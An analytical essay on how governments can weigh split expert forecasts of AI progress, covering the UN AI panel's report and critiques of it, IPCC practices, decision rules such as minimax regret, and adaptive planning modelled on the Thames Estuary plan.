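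The Safety Report became dated quickly. It covered evidence published before December 2025, when AI could complete software tasks of about half an hour 80% of the time. The report said that if the trend continued, AI could manage tasks of several hours by 2027. AI reached three hours by May 2026. It has passed its level of October 2025, when the OECD stopped collecting evidence, so progress can no longer stall there, though it could still stall at a higher level.

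### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals rather than as representatives of their governments. Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. Its mandate is to document "international scientific consensus and disagreements" and to inform policy without prescribing it.

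The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) includes a disclaimer in which the members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer adds that no member is expected to endorse every point. An outsider therefore can't tell whether all 40 members supported a particular finding or 25 did.

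The pages on AI's future contain no probabilities, years or named opposing views. They list developments for the short, medium and long term, ending with self-improving agents and an "exponential acceleration of the technology". Apart from a remark about shortages of energy and data, they don't reflect the view that current methods will reach a plateau. Elsewhere the panel mentions that "some forecasters" expect AI to speed up progress by contributing to its own development, which at least implies that others don't.

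Nobody can check these forecasts because they have no dates. The panel expects reasoning models to become mainstream in the short term, but five months earlier Bengio and colleagues had described them as already mainstream. The panel also lists seven areas in which it can't yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs, the environment and biological weapons. The list omits the speed of AI progress, even though the Safety Report treats it as a major gap in the evidence.

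The panel did much better at reporting disagreement about economics. In its lowest forecast, AI adds less than 1% to productivity over ten years, and in a middle one it raises output by 5 to 7%. In one scenario of full automation, output grows tenfold while wages fall sharply. The panel explains that forecasts differ mainly because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and whether it will create new kinds of work. It also reports conflicting evidence on jobs, citing an American study in which young workers in occupations exposed to AI fared worse and Danish data that show almost no effect.

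However, a footnote in the same chapter is misleading. It describes what appears to be Karger and colleagues' survey, and says the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI, "not whether AI advances". The economists in that survey disagreed widely about how far AI would advance, though this had little effect on their growth forecasts. A security agency that relied on the footnote would think economists agreed about how far AI will advance, which is the question the agency cares about most.

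### The dispute over independence

A week after the report appeared, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden criticized its "smoothed broad consensus" in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). They asked the panel to publish competing views with the basis for each, and to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is. They also asked how the panel settles its text when members disagree. They seem clearly right on this point, since recording disagreement is part of the panel's mandate.

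Their concern about money is harder to assess. The panel names its donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts or conditions, and it publishes no declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues stress that this isn't evidence of improper influence, but they want individual declarations and a standing committee to handle conflicts of interest. Dignum sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, so this criticism doesn't come from an opponent of the idea.

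They also asked whether governments can filter what the panel publishes. The report answers this in part, stating that the panel had full discretion over the content and that the views are not those of the United Nations. It doesn't describe the procedure that protected this discretion. The year before, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested that a separate advisory council review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have made political influence easier to see, because readers could have compared the scientists' text with the council's objections.

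Another complaint is that the panel warns against companies testing their own products, yet relies heavily on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The complaint applies more to some findings than to others. The panel's account of AI finding flaws in software draws on Anthropic's reports about its own models. The estimate of how fast AI's time horizon grows comes from METR, which is independent but needs the companies' cooperation for some of its work.

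The complaint about framing is weaker. Tucker and colleagues think the report puts advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and gives existing harms "much thinner treatment", but whole chapters deal with human rights, neglected languages and child safety. They also accuse the panel of dismissing existing regulation, although the panel wrote that "most instruments needed already exist". Their stronger point is that the panel never explained how it chose and ranked its subjects. Without an explanation, readers can't tell whether a topic is prominent because the evidence is strong or because several members study it.

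The two assessments also share people and sources. Bengio leads one and co-leads the other, two other panel members were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, and the panel cites that report repeatedly. A government that finds the same claim in both shouldn't count it as confirmed twice.

### Who should look for consensus

Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, who contributed to the Safety Report, thinks it should remain a summary of evidence. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, he separates three jobs: producing evidence, summarising it, and helping scientists agree on what it means. He argued in 2025 that nobody was doing the third for AI policy. The AI summits couldn't do it, because their agenda shifts with politics. At the first summit, in 2023, the American vice president spoke about the full range of AI's dangers, but at the 2025 summit her successor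 said he had come to talk about opportunity instead.

Bommasani proposes building consensus at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests a permanent working group that meets through the year, a category for papers that try to reconcile conflicting evidence, and public debates with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He recommends starting with technical questions that delay policy, such as which tests of AI models are reliable and whether rules should apply to models above a certain amount of training computation.

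He expects colleagues to object that AI researchers are too divided. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently before the IPCC, and that people with opposed views can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. This is a good argument for seeking agreement on measurement, but it gives less reason to expect agreement on forecasts. In 2023, sceptical and concerned forecasters discussed the risk of catastrophe from AI for eight weeks and barely changed their estimates. The question of how fast capabilities will grow may prove just as divisive.

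NeurIPS has drawbacks as a host for this work. Companies employ many of its attendees and provide much of its funding. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage these ties with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers. Machine-learning researchers also have limited expertise in how firms adopt technology or how governments respond to it, which matters for two of the three main cruxes.

Bommasani also worries that rival consensus bodies would fragment opinion. Oppenheimer and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson from the missing ice and wanted competing teams to assess particular dangers. For AI forecasts, competing teams seem safer. If two groups reach different answers, a government learns that the question is open, whereas a single body might settle on a compromise that few of its members believe.

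### What carries over from climate

The IPCC is the usual model for these proposals. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, concluded from climate policy that countries with different interests need a shared scientific understanding of a problem before they can act together. Such an understanding is harder to reach for AI than for climate.

Climate scientists who disagreed about climate sensitivity in 2013 still shared most of their physics, but AI experts have no comparable shared theory. Scaling laws come closest, but Bengio and colleagues call them "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees", and they might fail at scales nobody has tried. The laws also predict scores on technical measures better than they predict usefulness. For example, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 even though it had improved about as much as the laws implied.

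Anyone can examine the temperature record, but AI companies hold much of the best evidence about AI research. The UN panel notes that government experts mainly see the test results developers choose to share. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's assessment. Assessors can't fully explain their reasoning if it depends on evidence that outsiders can't see, but they can say which judgements rest on confidential material and how far that material changed their minds.

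AI also changes faster than the climate. The IPCC could wait eight years for scientists to resolve their disagreement about climate sensitivity, but the Safety Report's figures were out of date within months. The Oxford Martin group proposed public drafts from each working group every six months, with extra reports when something important happens. The UN panel plans short briefs between annual reports, and its next annual report should appear in time for UN talks in May 2027. The AI Futures Project expects that by then, full automation of AI research will be less than eight months away or will already have happened.

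Several of the IPCC's practices would be useful in AI assessments. Climate scientists project the warming that would follow from each of several emission paths, rather than predicting how much carbon dioxide people will emit. This separates disagreements about physics from disagreements about politics. AI assessors could similarly ask for forecasts with and without limits on the supply of chips. They could also write down their own estimates before any discussion, as the IPCC's guidance recommends, and publish an account of how they reached each judgement.

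Bengio and colleagues can't model a runaway feedback loop in AI research, but the Safety Report still includes rapid acceleration alongside its other scenarios. It has therefore already avoided the mistake of the 2007 sea-level table, whose main range excluded an effect that scientists couldn't yet model.

If AI assessments followed the IPCC rule that authors may state a likelihood only when they have high confidence in it, they could include almost nothing about the next five years. It is better to publish probabilities and label them as low-confidence. The IPCC's preference for reasoned agreement over voting also fits AI poorly, because when a panel stays divided, a government needs to know how many members hold each view.

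### Rewriting the split panel's report

Suppose the split panel has 20 members. Ten think it is likely that AI will be doing AI research with no human researchers by the end of 2029, and ten think it is very unlikely. If an official reports their average of 45% to a minister as "about as likely as not", the minister has no way of knowing that the panel is split and that none of its members holds that view.

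A better version would describe the disagreement. The example would be more realistic if the answers within each camp varied a little around 80% and 10%. The reasons, dates and policy figures are also invented.

> Twenty experts estimated the chance that AI will be doing AI research with no human researchers by the end of 2029, if no government deliberately slows development. Ten gave 70 to 90%, averaging 80%, and ten gave 5 to 15%, averaging 10%. The organisers invited ten people who had predicted fast progress and ten who had predicted slow progress, so the even split doesn't show the balance of opinion in the field. The first group expects each improvement in AI to speed up the next, and cites the recent acceleration at leading companies. Six of its members rely mainly on data from the same company. The second group expects AI research to run short of computing power for experiments, and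 to slow down when it reaches problems whose answers are hard to check. Four of its members rely mainly on the same economic model. Both groups accept that AI research has sped up, but they disagree about whether better software can keep speeding it up if the supply of chips grows no faster than usual. By March 2028 an outside evaluator will report whether any leading company improved its models at least twice as fast in 2027 as in the year to October 2026, after allowing for extra computing power. If one did, the first group expects to raise its estimate to about 90%, and the second to about 30%. If none did, they expect to lower their estimates to about 50% and 5%. On the government's own figures for costs and harm, it should require companies to report how much of their research AI does if the chance is above 3%, place inspectors in the leading companies if it is above 20%, and require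 a licence for fully automated research if it is above 50%. The first group's estimates justify all three measures, and the second group's justify only the reporting rule.

The statement gives every forecast as a number because readers tend to interpret words such as "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the writer meant. It gives the size of each camp, with a warning about how the organisers chose the experts. It also mentions where experts share sources, so the minister can see that ten experts don't necessarily have ten separate reasons.

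The organisers can check whether the experts' answers about future evidence are consistent with their current estimates. An expert's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely they think each result is. If the first group sees a 75% chance of the fast result, its average future estimate is 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%, which matches its current estimate. If the second group sees a 20% chance of the fast result, its average is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%, which also matches. An expert who expects to raise their estimate whatever the evaluator finds has made a mistake and should raise it now.

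The evaluator's result will probably leave the two groups far apart. Their estimates differ by 70 percentage points now, and would differ by 60 after a fast result or 45 after a slow one. The result would still help the minister judge which group had forecast better. A minister who began by trusting both groups equally, then adjusted that trust according to how well each had forecast the result, would raise their own estimate from 45% to about 77% after a fast result or lower it to about 16% after a slow one.

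Based on those figures, the minister should introduce the reporting rule and the inspectors now, add the licence if the fast result arrives, and withdraw the inspectors if it doesn't. The minister could have used the "as likely as not" sentence to justify introducing the rule and the inspectors, but wouldn't have known from it when to revisit these decisions.

### Objections to publishing the split

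A statement like this could make a fringe opinion look respectable. If 19 experts agreed and one didn't, giving each side a paragraph of equal length would badly mislead readers, and even modest dissent can reduce public support for a policy. The organisers should state the numbers first and give a lone dissenter a sentence instead of half the page. They could also require everyone to give forecasts that others can score and to answer the main objections in writing. This wouldn't keep out every crank or paid advocate. But leaving out minority views also causes problems, as the IPCC found with West Antarctica, and neither view on the split panel is fringe.

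Publishing two forecasts might also let officials choose the one that suits their plans, as they already can because forecasts from both camps are easy to find. An official average wouldn't prevent this, because whoever selects the panel can shift the average. If the thresholds are published, a minister who refuses to pay for inspectors has to explain why the first group deserves less than about 14% of the weight. A lobbyist who quotes only "experts say 80%" is a greater danger. Putting both figures in the same sentence makes that a little harder, though it won't stop someone determined to mislead.

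The most serious objection to thresholds is that they turn scientists into policymakers. The Safety Report is not allowed to recommend policies, and the UN panel is not allowed to prescribe them. A threshold such as "inspectors are worthwhile above 20%" leaves the government to decide whether the chance is above 20% and whether to accept the calculation, so it isn't by itself a recommendation. But the figure depends on how much someone thinks a harm matters, and choosing three policies to list leaves out every other policy. Expertise in AI doesn't qualify anyone to make those choices.

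The government should therefore choose the policies and supply the values, and its own analysts should calculate the thresholds in a separate annex. The scientists would sign only the forecasts, the reasons and the tests. Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel would have to change its rules to publish these, because the Safety Report must already explain where and why experts disagree, and the panel's mandate already includes documenting disagreement.

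## Choosing a policy without an agreed probability

The minister has to choose a policy even though the split panel has given two forecasts and no agreed probability. Suppose the government has three options. It could wait and keep its present rules. It could build the capacity to test AI systems and intervene, by hiring technical staff, getting access to the leading companies and passing the laws it would need in an emergency. Or it could impose strict limits on automated AI research now.

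Government analysts estimate the total loss under each policy, counting harm from AI, the cost of the policy and any benefits people would miss. They set the loss from being caught unprepared at 100 units and measure the other losses relative to it. The figures in this example are invented.

| Policy | Loss if AI is on course to do all AI research by the end of 2029 | Loss if it is not |
|---|---|---|
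| Wait | 100 | 0 |
| Build capacity | 40 | 5 |
| Strict limits now | 20 | 30 |

The columns are labeled "on course" because strict limits might prevent full automation. The experts forecast what will happen if no government deliberately slows development, so the analysts have to compare the policies on the same basis. The 20 units in the bottom row include losses from the limits themselves and from whatever danger remains.

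If p is the probability of full automation, the expected loss is 100p for waiting, 40p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 35p for capacity, and 20p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 10p for limits.

| Policy | Expected loss at 10% | At 45% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 10 | 45 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 8.5 | 20.75 | 33 |
| Strict limits now | 29 | 25.5 | 22 |

Capacity has the lowest expected loss at any probability from about 8% to 56%. Someone who believes the 10% camp and someone who adopts the panel's 45% average should therefore both choose capacity. Someone who believes the 80% camp should choose limits.

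Capacity is also easier than limits for the opposing camp to accept. The 80% camp rates capacity 11 units worse than its first choice, while the 10% camp rates limits 20.5 units worse than its first choice. But the 10% camp prefers capacity to waiting by only 1.5 units, and any member whose forecast was 5% would rather wait.

### Rules that do without a probability

A minister who doesn't trust any single probability can still rule out waiting. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if the first does at least as well under every probability the decision-maker takes seriously. Capacity beats waiting at every probability from 10 to 80%. It doesn't beat limits at every probability in that range, so the minister needs another rule to choose between capacity and limits.

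The minister could choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. The worst losses are 100 for waiting, 40 for capacity and 30 for limits, so the minister would choose limits. This rule does not account for the 20 units that even the best policy loses if full automation is coming.

The statistician L. J. Savage's rule does take account of it. Regret is how much worse a choice turned out than the best choice for the outcome that occurred:

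regret = loss under the chosen policy − smallest loss under any policy in the same outcome

| Policy | Regret if AI is on course | Regret if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Build capacity | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Strict limits now | 0 | 30 | 30 |

Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the minister chooses capacity, the policy whose largest regret is smallest. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) reports that Savage considered this a practical rule of thumb for groups that are vague about probabilities, provided everyone is certain that the largest loss under at least one policy would be acceptably small.

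The rule has a serious flaw, because adding an option that nobody wants can change the choice between the others. Suppose someone proposes banning all large-scale AI training, with a loss of 5 if AI is on course for full automation and 60 if it isn't. The lowest possible loss in the first outcome falls from 20 to 5, so the largest regret for capacity rises from 20 to 35. The largest regret is still 30 for limits and is 60 for the ban, so the minister would now choose limits. A lobbyist who wanted limits could therefore get them by proposing a ban that had no chance of being chosen.

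Lempert and colleagues also fault the rule because it can give too much importance to very unlikely disasters and ignores how many people hold each view. If 19 members of the panel said 10% and one said 80%, the table of regrets would be the same.

A minister can use the forecasts without settling on a single probability. In *Maxmin expected utility*, Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989) proposed working with a set of probabilities. The minister finds each policy's highest expected loss across the set and chooses the policy with the lowest. If credible forecasts range from 10 to 80%, the highest expected losses are 80 for waiting, 33 for capacity and 29 for limits, so the minister would choose limits. If the highest credible forecast were below about 69%, the minister would choose capacity.

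Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule by weakening a standard principle of rational choice. Under the standard principle, someone who prefers option A to option B should also prefer a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when C has the same result whatever happens, because an uncertain C might work as a hedge. For example, a bet that pays £100 if full automation arrives and a bet that pays £100 if it doesn't are both hard to value. A coin toss between them gives a 50% chance of £100 whatever the probability of automation, so someone who dislikes unknown probabilities can reasonably prefer the coin toss to either bet.

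The main objection is that the rule is too cautious, since the minister considers only the least favourable probability for each policy. The minister judges capacity as if the 80% camp were right and limits as if the 10% camp were right. A milder version takes a weighted average of each policy's highest and lowest expected losses. Equal weights give the same results as a probability of 45%, so the minister would choose capacity. The minister would choose limits only if the highest loss got more than 77% of the weight.

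The philosopher John Broome rejects all such rules. He accepts that climate policymakers lack firm probabilities but tells them to "stick with expected value theory" and do their best with the numbers they have. This would at least keep the minister's decisions consistent with one another. But with the panel split, the minister's best estimate could be almost any probability between 10 and 80%, and the choice of policy changes at 56%.

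### Higher stakes and higher confidence

People usually want more evidence before making a big decision than a small one. *Climate change assessments*, a 2017 paper by Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill, compares building a nuclear plant near a town with getting on a bus without a ticket. Each carries a small, imprecise chance of a bad result. Suppose an accident would be 100,000 times worse than the fine, and the benefits of nuclear power 100,000 times greater than those of a free ride. Anyone who maximises expected value, or who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, must treat the two decisions alike, because multiplying every gain and loss by the same number doesn't change which option either rule favours.

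Hill's rule allows more caution when the stakes are higher. The decision-maker starts with a small set of best-estimate probabilities and surrounds it with larger sets, each more likely than the last to contain the right one. The smallest set is enough for a minor decision, but for a major one the decision-maker applies a rule such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's to a larger set.

Suppose a minister finds the 10% camp somewhat more convincing. If each unit of loss is worth £1 million, the minister might rely on that camp alone and choose capacity. If each unit is worth £1 billion, the minister might allow for both camps, which would mean choosing limits. The 10% camp could fairly complain that, by its own forecast, this extra caution has an expected cost of more than £20 billion.

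The rule needs only a ranking of confidence, such as low, medium and high. This suits scientific panels, which can rarely say they are exactly twice as confident in one claim as in another. The rule also separates facts from values, because scientists judge how confident they are and the government decides how much confidence the decision requires.

Its main problem is the lack of a common scale for confidence. One group's "high confidence" might be another's "medium", and the minister might use the terms differently from both. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill acknowledge this and suggest developing a shared scale. A later commentator recommended that the IPCC not adopt a related proposal of theirs, which *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025) defends.

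Their most practical suggestion is to report the same quantity at more than one level of confidence. In their example, a panel might have medium confidence that the chance of very high climate sensitivity is below 10%, and high confidence that it is below 20%. A panel that reports only one partly decides for its readers how cautious to be. An AI panel could easily report both estimates, and the minister could tell it beforehand which level of confidence the decision requires.

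### If capacity comes too late

The case for capacity depends heavily on the loss of 40 units in the first table, which is based on the assumption that the government can intervene in time. If AI research sped up within a few months, officials might still be reading test results when the damage occurred. Suppose this delay raises the loss under capacity from 40 to 90.

Capacity then has an expected loss of 5 + 85p and is never the best policy. Waiting is best when p is below about 27%, and limits are best when it is higher. The 10% camp would now wait, while the 80% camp and anyone using the 45% average would choose limits. Minimax regret also favors limits, because the largest regret under capacity rises to 70.

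Much smaller changes can undo the agreement. At a probability of 45%, capacity beats limits only if its loss under full automation is below about 51, and at 10%, it beats waiting only if that loss is below 55. Suppose the minister isn't sure capacity will work in time, and the loss is 40 if it does and 90 if it doesn't. A minister who puts the probability of full automation at 45% should then choose capacity only if it has at least a 79% chance of working in time, and one who puts it at 10% only if it has at least a 70% chance.

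The experts' disagreement about takeoff therefore matters even to a minister who has settled on a probability. If the gradualists are right, inspectors would probably have time to act, but anyone who expects a rapid takeoff should put the loss for capacity much closer to 90. The government should therefore ask the panel both whether full automation will arrive by 2029 and how much warning it would get.

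*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance (2025)* recommends giving policymakers the resources to act early and scale up their response, along with rules that adapt quickly to changing conditions. Adaptable rules are essential because if a testing team finds a dangerous system but must wait two years for a new law, the outcome is close to the 90-unit case, however good the tests are.

### What it is worth to find out first

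If the minister could learn whether full automation was coming before having to choose a policy, the best choice would be to impose limits if it was and wait if it wasn't. At a 45% probability of full automation, the expected loss would then be 0.45 × 20 + 0.55 × 0 = 9. The best policy without that knowledge has an expected loss of 20.75, so the value of information is 11.75 units. It is 6.5 units at 10% and 6 units at 80%, so an answer should be worth almost the same to both camps.

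No one can give the minister a certain answer, but the evaluator's report that the split panel expects by March 2028 would give a partial one. A minister who trusts both camps equally gives a fast result a 47.5% chance. As the rewritten panel statement showed, that minister's probability of fast growth would move to about 77% after a fast result and 16% after a slow one. Choosing limits after a fast result and capacity after a slow one would then be best, with an average loss of 16.1 units. The report is therefore worth about 4.7 units, or 40% of the value of a certain answer.

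This calculation assumes that waiting until March 2028 does no harm. A more realistic plan is for the minister to build capacity now and add limits if the result is fast. If limits work as well in 2028 as they would today, and their losses add to the 5 units for building capacity, the expected loss is about 18.5 units, which is lower than with capacity alone. But if the delay raises the loss from limits under full automation from 20 units to more than about 26, adding them after a fast result is no longer worthwhile.

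Economists have a related argument for keeping choices open. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a wilderness when development can't be undone and nobody yet knows how much people will value the wilderness. As an invented example, suppose developing a valley now is worth 20, and preserving it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30 with equal probability. Preservation is worth 15 on average, so development looks better.

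Now suppose the government will learn the valley's value in ten years, and that developing it then would be worth 18. If the government waits, it can keep the valley if it turns out to be worth 30 and develop it if it turns out to be worth 0. The average value of waiting is (30 + 18) ÷ 2 = 24, so the government should leave the valley alone for now, even if it is indifferent to risk.

Economists use "option value" for two different amounts here, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. If a government delayed and learned nothing, its best choice would be to develop later, which is worth 18. The chance to learn adds 6, and this first amount is called the quasi-option value. Delaying without learning is worth 2 less than developing now, so the net benefit of delaying is 4, which is the second amount. A minister who hears that waiting has an option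 value of 6 should ask whether anyone has subtracted the 2 lost by delaying.

Both supporters and opponents of limits on AI can appeal to option value. Supporters can point out that nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, or undo a catastrophe. Opponents can reply that researchers who move abroad may not come back and that an abandoned project may never restart. The OECD notes that policy costs can also be irreversible, for example when they involve equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. Option value therefore favours whichever policy is easier to reverse, whether regulation or delay, after allowing for the harm each mistake would do.

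It is also weaker when governments can act in small steps. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value change when a developer can choose any amount of development instead of all or none. A government that could tighten limits a little each year would face a different problem from the one in the loss table.

### Testing a policy against thousands of futures

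So far the minister has compared three policies in two outcomes. Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems with far more policies and outcomes. A robust policy performs reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts use a computer to search for futures in which a policy fails, redesign the policy to deal with them, and search again.

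The researchers demonstrated the method on economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century, using a simple model that divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. No policy with a fixed level of effort did well in every simulated future. Setting a ten-year target for pollution relative to output worked better, but a computer search turned up futures in which meeting the target would wreck the South's economy. They then added a rule that relaxed the target whenever its annual cost exceeded 1% of a region's output.

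The safety valve had high regret in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst of them, pollution grew unchecked and caused repeated epidemics. Lempert and colleagues couldn't say how likely these 51 futures were, so they calculated how likely the futures would have to be to change the decision. A policy that enforced its targets at any cost became the better choice only if each of the 51 was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, which would give the 51 a combined probability of about 19%. A decision-maker who can't choose an exact probability may still be able to say whether it is above or below 19%.

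RAND colleagues then tried to make the policy fail by introducing surprises, including a global epidemic and a technological breakthrough. With the breakthrough, the minister should switch if the futures in which the safety valve fails are only about five times as likely as the others, but the safety valve still looked like a good choice.

The method still relies on some assumptions about probability. It treats the sampled futures within each group as equally likely, so a different way of sampling them could change the answer. It also requires a model that can produce the futures that matter. Lempert and colleagues rejected a more detailed global model partly because it assumed that markets would keep working, so it couldn't simulate a breakdown. A model of AI progress built only from scaling laws would have the same weakness, since it could never produce a plateau. Analysts would need several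 models, including some built by people who think the others are wrong.

Analysts applying the method to the loss table would start with the failure that has already appeared, in which capacity comes too late. They would try to improve the policy before abandoning it. For example, the legislature could approve emergency limits in advance so inspectors could impose them within days. The analysts would then search for futures in which this version fails, perhaps because of a false alarm or because the research had moved to another country.

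### Planning for the Thames

Flood planners in London have used a simpler method, called adaptive pathways, for more than a decade. The Thames Barrier, which opened in 1984, protects the city from storm surges, and a replacement could cost billions of pounds. When the planners began work in 2002, nobody knew how far the water would rise. Their central estimate was that extreme water levels would rise 90 cm by 2100, but their worst plausible case was 4.2 metres, which they later reduced to 2.7 metres.

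The planners mapped out four sequences of work instead of choosing one of these figures. The sequences ranged from improving the existing barrier to building a new barrage, and they hardly differed until the sea had risen by more than 50 cm. Even then, switching between them would be cheap. The government could therefore start by repairing and raising existing defences, which made sense in every case. Lowering the worst-case estimate by 1.5 metres didn't change this first step.

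The planners estimated the water level at which each later measure would be needed and how long it would take to build. They worked backwards from these estimates to set a trigger, an observable event agreed in advance that determines when a policy is reviewed or changed. They chose ten indicators to watch, including the average sea level and the height of storm surges. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes reviews every five years and a revised plan every ten. The agency published a summary of its 15-year review in August 2026, according to *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)*, so the monitoring has continued under several governments.

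In the plan's first full revision, in 2023, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction (*Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*). It moved the deadline for upgrading defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It also allowed 10 to 15 years, instead of five, for planning the upgrades downstream. The costs and benefits of the main options had become more similar, so the agency kept them all open.

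Some of these changes came from a better estimate of how long the work would take. A government can similarly be right about AI and still act too late because it misjudged how long its own response would take. It may also depend on others. The Environment Agency owns only 12% of the estuary's flood defences, according to the chair of the estuary's advisory group in an agency press release, so landowners and local authorities have to act too.

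Adaptive pathways suit the Thames unusually well. The existing barrier gave London strong protection, cheap repairs could extend it by decades, and sea level was the main thing to monitor. AI policymakers have less time and no single measure as clear as the height of a river.

How early a government needs to act depends on how fast AI advances. Suppose AI now makes AI research twice as fast, and strict limits must be in force before it makes research 16 times as fast. The government needs two years to introduce them. If the multiplier doubles every year, it will reach 16 in three years, so the government can set its trigger at 4 and start work in a year. If it doubles every six months, it will reach 16 in 18 months, so the government should have started six months ago, before AI had sped up research.

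Under an adaptive plan for AI, the government therefore has to shorten its response time as well as watch for warnings. If preparing the law and hiring staff now would let it impose limits within six months of a warning, it could set the trigger at 8 even on the faster trend. Expert disagreement about the rate of progress would still matter, but it would be about when AI will reach the trigger, which the government wouldn't have to settle in advance.

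### Where values decide

Better forecasts can't settle every disagreement in the loss table, because ministers can weigh losses differently without being mistaken about AI. Suppose two ministers both accept a probability of 45%. One puts the loss from unnecessary limits at 30 units and chooses capacity. The other thinks slower economic growth matters much less and puts that loss at 15 units, so for that minister limits have a lower expected loss (17.25 units) than capacity (20.75 units).

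Sometimes values make less difference. A minister who accepts a probability of 80% should prefer limits over capacity unless the loss from unnecessary limits would exceed 85 units, nearly three times the original estimate. Analysts can run the same check on every number in the table and tell the minister which judgements could change the decision.

A total can also hide who bears the losses. Strict limits might mostly hurt investors and patients waiting for new medicines, while unchecked automation might first hurt workers who lose their jobs. Lempert and colleagues scored each policy on four separate measures instead of combining them. Some measures counted only the rich North, and others counted the whole world or gave weight to the environment. People could support a policy that did well on all four without agreeing on which measure was right. Where the measures conflicted, somebody had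 to choose between them, and a more accurate model would not have changed that.

How cautious to be also depends on values. Given the same forecasts and losses, a minister who minimises the largest regret chooses capacity, while one who minimises the worst loss chooses limits. The minister should choose the rule before seeing which policy it favours, because otherwise they could pick a defensible rule to justify the policy they already wanted.

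## Policies proposed and adopted while experts disagree

Governments have started to regulate AI without waiting for experts to agree about how fast it will improve. The people advising them also disagree about how much evidence a policy needs, so a person's forecast of AI progress may not determine whether they support licences for AI models or want companies to publish their safety tests.

### Whether risk probabilities should guide policy

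Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who consider AI a normal technology, think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. They explain why in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact largely from physics. People who forecast extinction from AI have no similar past events or tested theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their numbers as guesses.

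In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, and another quarter put it at 0.25% or less. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Track records can't show whose guess is best, because exaggerating rare dangers barely affects a forecaster's score. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second exaggerates a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. But if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, the two differ on only one question in a hundred, and usually by less than a percentage point. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

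Those figures assume that the forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, about 100,000 questions would be enough under the first rule. That is still far more than anyone could ask about AI catastrophes, so the argument holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of extinction forecasts applies much less to the split panel. They accept that milestones in AI progress can be usefully forecast, because forecasters can build a track record on similar questions. The panel's question resembles a milestone question more than an extinction question, and everyone will know the answer in about three years. But a minister can't learn from the panel's probabilities how much harm full automation would cause, and estimates of that harm have the weaknesses Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

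They also object on moral grounds that a government should be able to justify limits on freedom to the people it restricts, and it can't do that with a number that reasonable people can reject. This is a good argument against basing a ban on a survey average. It is less clearly an argument for leaving companies alone, since people can also reasonably object to bearing a risk that a company has decided is small.

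Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk. A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it's hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it. The reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but added that they should also help if it is high.

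### Making society harder to damage

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists policies that should help however AI turns out, such as hiring technical experts into government, building early warning systems and protecting whistleblowers. It separates these from policies that help only if AI is a normal technology. For example, releasing powerful models for anyone to download spreads defensive tools widely and prevents a few companies from dominating, but would make a superintelligent system harder to control.

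They don't expect a compromise between the camps to work for this second group, because a policy that protects against one danger can worsen the other. They recommend cautiously promoting open models and competition for now, while preparing to change course. Changing course would be hard with open models, because a government can't recall them.

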